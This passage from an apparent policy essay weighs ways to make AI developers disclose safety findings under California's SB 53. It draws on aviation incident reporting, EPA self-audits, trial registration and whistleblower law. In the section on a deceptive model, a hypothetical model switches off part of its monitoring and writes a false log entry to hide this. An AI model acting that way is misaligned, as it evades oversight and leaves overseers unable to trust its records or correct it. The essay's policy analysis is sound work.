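Required tests can miss a product's most important effects. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, reviewed 55 large heart trials and noted that the FDA had approved all the treatments involved. One of the trials, published in 1991, found that drugs used to suppress irregular heartbeats increased deaths, a harm that the tests required for approval had not revealed.

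An AI company could similarly pass every required test while its model had a problem that none of the tests covered. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose letting outside auditors choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company prefers. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", similar to the American board that oversees accounting firms, that could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation.

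Of the AI laws, the EU Code comes closest to imposing a duty to test. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required yearly outside audits, according to a California Assembly analysis, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require these audits.

### Confidential reports and limited immunity in aviation

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 two months later. United shared the lesson only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in May 1975, but pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. The programme's director, Linda Connell, called immunity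 "the big incentive" to report (General Aviation News (2012)).

A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake has ten days to send NASA a report. Two analysts screen it within five working days and may phone the pilot for details. NASA then returns the part of the form with the pilot's name, as proof of the report, and destroys the original. An anonymous version of many reports goes into a public database. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still put the violation on record, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence.

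This immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incidents that show a pilot is incompetent. It also doesn't cover pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The FAA may not ask NASA who filed a report. It also may not use the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes, according to a presentation by NASA (2021).

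By the end of 2023, the programme had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports. Connell told NBAA (2012), a business aviation group, that the reports led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. She also said that NASA had not revealed any reporter's identity in the first million reports.

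These numbers don't show how many reports immunity added, because there is no similar programme without immunity to compare them with. The number of reports also depends on how much people fly, and it fell 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference page on the programme, warns against using the counts to measure how common a problem is. Still, immunity probably helped a lot, because without it pilots risked their careers by reporting.

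The invented example from the section on reporting duties shows how much protection an AI company might need. A test there costs 2, a clean result earns 5, and there is a 20% chance of finding a flaw. If disclosing a flaw costs *D*, testing is worth

0.8 × 5 − 0.2*D* − 2 = 2 − 0.2*D*,

so the company tests only if *D* is below 10. Confidentiality and immunity would have to reduce the cost of disclosure from 30 to less than a third of that.

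Unlike a pilot, who gains little from an accidental mistake, an AI company may profit for months from a model it suspects is unsafe. Immunity would therefore have to exclude risks that the company knowingly took, as aviation's version excludes deliberate violations. Removing names also works less well for AI, because there are thousands of pilots, but a description of an unusual new model might be enough to identify one of five developers.

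The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps incident reports confidential but gives the companies that file them no immunity. The state's emergency services office may pass the reports to other state agencies and the federal government, and nothing in the law stops the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow best practices, but they warn against leaving victims with nobody to sue.

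### Reduced penalties for self-audits

The 1991 chemical amnesty was a one-time offer, but the EPA also has a standing Audit Policy. It waives or reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. This makes an audit less risky, because finding a violation no longer leads to the full fine.

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined whether factories and other facilities improved after using the policy. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations to others in the same industry with the same recent record of inspections, violations and enforcement. The full sample had 19,986 facilities. They counted accidental releases of toxic chemicals, for instance from a ruptured tank.

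| Change after disclosure, compared with similar facilities | All facilities | Clean recent record | Recent violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental toxic releases | Down 20% | Down 23% | No clear change |
| Government inspections | Down 17% | Down 23% | No clear change |

The 20% fall meant about 0.35 fewer accidents a year at the average facility, down from about 1.7. Inspectors seem to have judged the facilities well, since they reduced their visits only where accidents also fell. The later published version, Toffel and Short (2011), also found that facilities complied better with the rules after disclosing.

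However, the facilities chose to disclose, so something else, such as a new manager who cared about safety, could have caused both the disclosure and the drop in accidents. The accident figures also came from the facilities' own reports. Other evidence on the policy is less favourable. Among 178 chemical facilities, those that used it had much the same emissions trend afterwards as those that didn't, and companies used it more often to disclose breaches of reporting rules than serious emissions.

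None of this shows how many audits the lower penalties prompted. That number matters most for AI because a developer might disclose a missing document to earn goodwill and still avoid difficult research on deception.

Legal privilege would let a company keep its audit out of court. The EPA has refused to grant explicit privilege to audit reports, even though companies worried that prosecutors would use them. The main objection to privilege is that someone harmed by a product could lose the best evidence that the company knew about the danger. Privilege might also discourage publication, because a company can usually lose the privilege by sharing the audit.

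SB 53 offers companies that report themselves neither privilege nor a set discount on fines. The fines are already small for a large developer, so a discount wouldn't save it much. Protection from private lawsuits would be worth more but harder to justify. The law does excuse false statements about catastrophic risk that were reasonable and made in good faith. This should help a company that publishes an honest finding and later learns it was wrong.

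### Registering a test before knowing the result

A company can also mislead people by measuring many things and publishing only the results that look good. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure 20 independent outcomes that each have a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Researchers who register a trial must say in advance which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked, so they can't pick the most favorable one after seeing the results.

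In 55 trials funded by a US government institute for heart, lung and blood research, Kaplan and Irvin found that favourable results became much rarer once registration was standard. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered before publication, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 later trials, all of which had been registered, only 2 (8%) did.

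Another of their results suggests why. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the trials, or 48% to 56%, which is close to the rate before 2000.

The timing doesn't prove that registration caused the fall. All the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain it. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The government institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas independent researchers had started most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations, such as a change in the use of placebos, since about the same share of trials used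 one in both periods.

Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before 2000, so researchers probably registered many of them partway through. Registration could have affected how researchers reported those trials, but not how they first designed them.

Studies of other trials have mixed results. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). But *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were just as likely as unregistered ones to favour the drug.

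Registering a trial also doesn't ensure that anyone publishes the results. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases* found disclosed results for only 83 of 344 registered trials (24%), though some may still have been running. Kaplan and Irvin found that the main results of 10 out of 84 large trials had never been published. These figures suggest that a duty to publish needs a deadline and someone to enforce it, though they don't show how many researchers broke a legal duty. A register makes enforcement easier because anyone can use it to list the trials with missing results.

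None of the frontier AI laws described here has a public register of planned tests. A law could require a developer to file the model version, the test, the number of attempts and the score that would count as dangerous before testing began. If the developer then published nothing, outsiders would know that it had a result, which they can't know in Polinsky and Shavell's model. California's duty to publish a framework and explain changes to it is a much weaker substitute.

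The main objection is that much alignment research is exploratory. Nobody can register a test for a behaviour they haven't thought of, and a researcher who notices something odd should follow it up immediately. A sensible rule would therefore apply only to tests a company uses to justify releasing a model or using it internally.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Protecting whistleblowers makes it harder for a company to hide a finding, because an employee can report it. SB 53 bars contracts that stop safety staff from going to the attorney general or federal authorities. It also makes retaliation cases easier to win. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can award legal fees and order temporary protection, and it must consider whether the company's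 actions would deter other staff from speaking up.

Kodama and Chen expected employees with contracts under EU law to gain enforceable protection in August 2026. They also describe an online tool for sending reports to the AI Office.

There are no figures yet on how protecting staff who report problems affects AI companies. California's attorney general must publish an anonymous summary of staff reports every year from January 2027, which should at least show whether people use the law. Aviation gives some reason for optimism, since many of its workers report problems when they feel protected. But pilots mostly don't have to accuse their employer, so the comparison is rough.

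Whistleblowing could also make a company investigate less. In the invented example, suppose the company may legally keep a flaw quiet, but there is a chance *p* that an employee reveals it, at the usual cost of 30. Testing is then worth

0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30*p* − 2 = 2 − 6*p*.

If the chance of a leak is more than one in three, the company does better by not testing. It might instead keep testing but tell fewer employees the results, which would make it harder for its alignment researchers to learn from one another.

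A duty to test would reduce this problem, because staff could report a skipped test. SB 53 already lets staff report this when the company promised the test in its framework. But the law's special protections cover only reports to officials and certain people inside the company, not findings that a researcher posts online or sends to a university, so they do little for other alignment researchers.

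### Public money for neglected research

The other remedies do little for research that no rule requires, such as work on theories of generalisation. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI companies do too little safety research because they pay for it upfront and much of the benefit goes to others. Governments can fund this research directly.

The Women's Health Initiative, a set of government-funded trials, is a good example from medicine. One trial found that a common combination of hormones did more harm than good on the trial's main measure of heart disease. A company that sold the hormones would have had little reason to pay for that finding. Kaplan and Irvin cite an estimate that the research returned about $140 for every dollar spent.

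The comparison of 83 heart trials with disclosed results suggests the same. Treatments met the trial's main goal in 55% of trials with industry funding and 25% of those without it. Companies may have chosen more promising treatments, but the gap would also appear if public funders were more willing to test doubtful ones.

Public money won't necessarily persuade a company to study its own models. If the government paid the full cost of the test in the invented example, testing would be worth −2 instead of −4 to a company that had to disclose the result, so it still wouldn't test. The money would probably do more good if it went to outside researchers, provided they could study the models. A company might also accept public money for work it had already planned.

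New York has its research centre at Binghamton, while California so far has only a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cloud. SB 53 set up a 14-member group to design CalCompute and report by January 1, 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the state funds it.

Insurers could also fund safety research, as they sometimes have in other industries, because fewer accidents mean fewer claims. Trout proposes requiring the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single insurer that they own together. That insurer would gain from research that made all its members safer, a benefit that no single company could capture for itself. But Trout notes that insurers in other industries have underpriced risks to win business and encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information.

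### A deceptive model under SB 53

Suppose engineers at a large developer are using an unreleased model to write code. On March 2, a safety researcher reading the logs finds that the model switched off part of its monitoring and wrote a false entry to hide this. Nobody had set up a test to provoke the behaviour.

Under SB 53, this is a critical safety incident only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The company makes that judgement first. It could argue that the model was only hiding a trivial coding mistake, or worry that a model willing to do this might also hide something worse. If the company decides the incident qualifies, it must tell the state by March 17. The report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use.

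If the company assesses the resulting catastrophic risk, its next regular summary to the state about internal use must also cover that assessment. But the law doesn't specify the summary's contents, so the company might describe the deception in one vague sentence.

The company doesn't have to tell the public anything until it releases the model. It must then publish summaries of its risk assessments, but it can redact sensitive details. If it abandons the model, it may never have to publish anything about the deception, but it can't mislead the public by claiming that its models never evade monitoring.

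If the company publishes the finding straight away, it may face bad press and lawsuits, and competitors may learn how it monitors its models. Publishing could also reveal that the company broke its own framework, and so expose it to a fine. SB 53 may protect the researcher if she takes the finding to the attorney general, but not if she posts the logs online.

The table adds each remedy to SB 53 separately.

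| Rule | What the company must report | What it may keep from the public | What it risks by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 alone | The incident, if it judges the risk serious enough | Everything until release, then sensitive details | Bad press, lawsuits, lost secrets and perhaps a fine |
| Duty to test | Also the results of follow-up tests | Same as SB 53 | Same risks, with more findings to explain |
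| Immunity for confidential reports | No more than before, but it has less reason to omit a doubtful case | Same as SB 53 | Bad press, lawsuits and lost secrets |
| Lower penalties for self-audits | No more than before, unless it wants the discount | Same as SB 53, plus the audit itself if the law grants privilege | A smaller fine, but the same bad press |
| Registration | Its plan for any follow-up test, and the result | Details that would help an attacker or competitor | Less embarrassment, if competitors must publish too |
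| Stronger whistleblower protection | No more than before, but staff can report what it omits | Same as SB 53, if nobody leaks it | Same risks, though silence becomes riskier too |
| Public research money | No more than before | Whatever it doesn't share with outside researchers | Same risks, though outsiders might publish first |

In this case, immunity would help most when the company decides whether the incident is serious enough to report. Registration would matter a week after the researcher found the false log entry, when the company tested whether the model did the same thing elsewhere and might be tempted to publish only the reassuring results. It wouldn't have helped anyone find the entry, since the researcher came across it by chance.

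### When the remedies conflict

If the company reports the deception in confidence, the state learns about it but researchers at other companies and universities don't. They might spend months trying to find the same behaviour, or use a monitoring system with the same weakness. This will happen more often under laws that rely more on secrecy to encourage reports.

Sharing reports among regulators would only partly help. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential AI reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials in a state without its own AI law could then learn about a reported incident, but alignment researchers still couldn't.

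NASA's solution is to publish the useful details without the names. An AI regulator could wait until several companies had reported similar behaviour and then describe it in general terms. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They also point out that a short delay can protect a company's plans. Embedded assessors could check that the summary was fair.

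Registration also conflicts with secrecy because a public plan for testing an unreleased model would reveal to competitors that the model exists, and a detailed list of test cases could end up in another model's training data. The company could instead file a sealed, dated plan with the regulator, who would open it when the results were due.

Immunity can also weaken the duty to test, because a company might test carelessly, report whatever it happened to find and expect forgiveness for the rest. Toffel and Short's results suggest being more generous to companies with good compliance records, but frontier developers haven't had legal duties long enough to build up much of a record. A law could instead make immunity depend on what the company does next. In the example, the developer would avoid a fine if it reported the false log entry by March 17, ran a registered follow-up test and published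 a usable account within, say, six months. If it missed the last deadline, it would lose the immunity.
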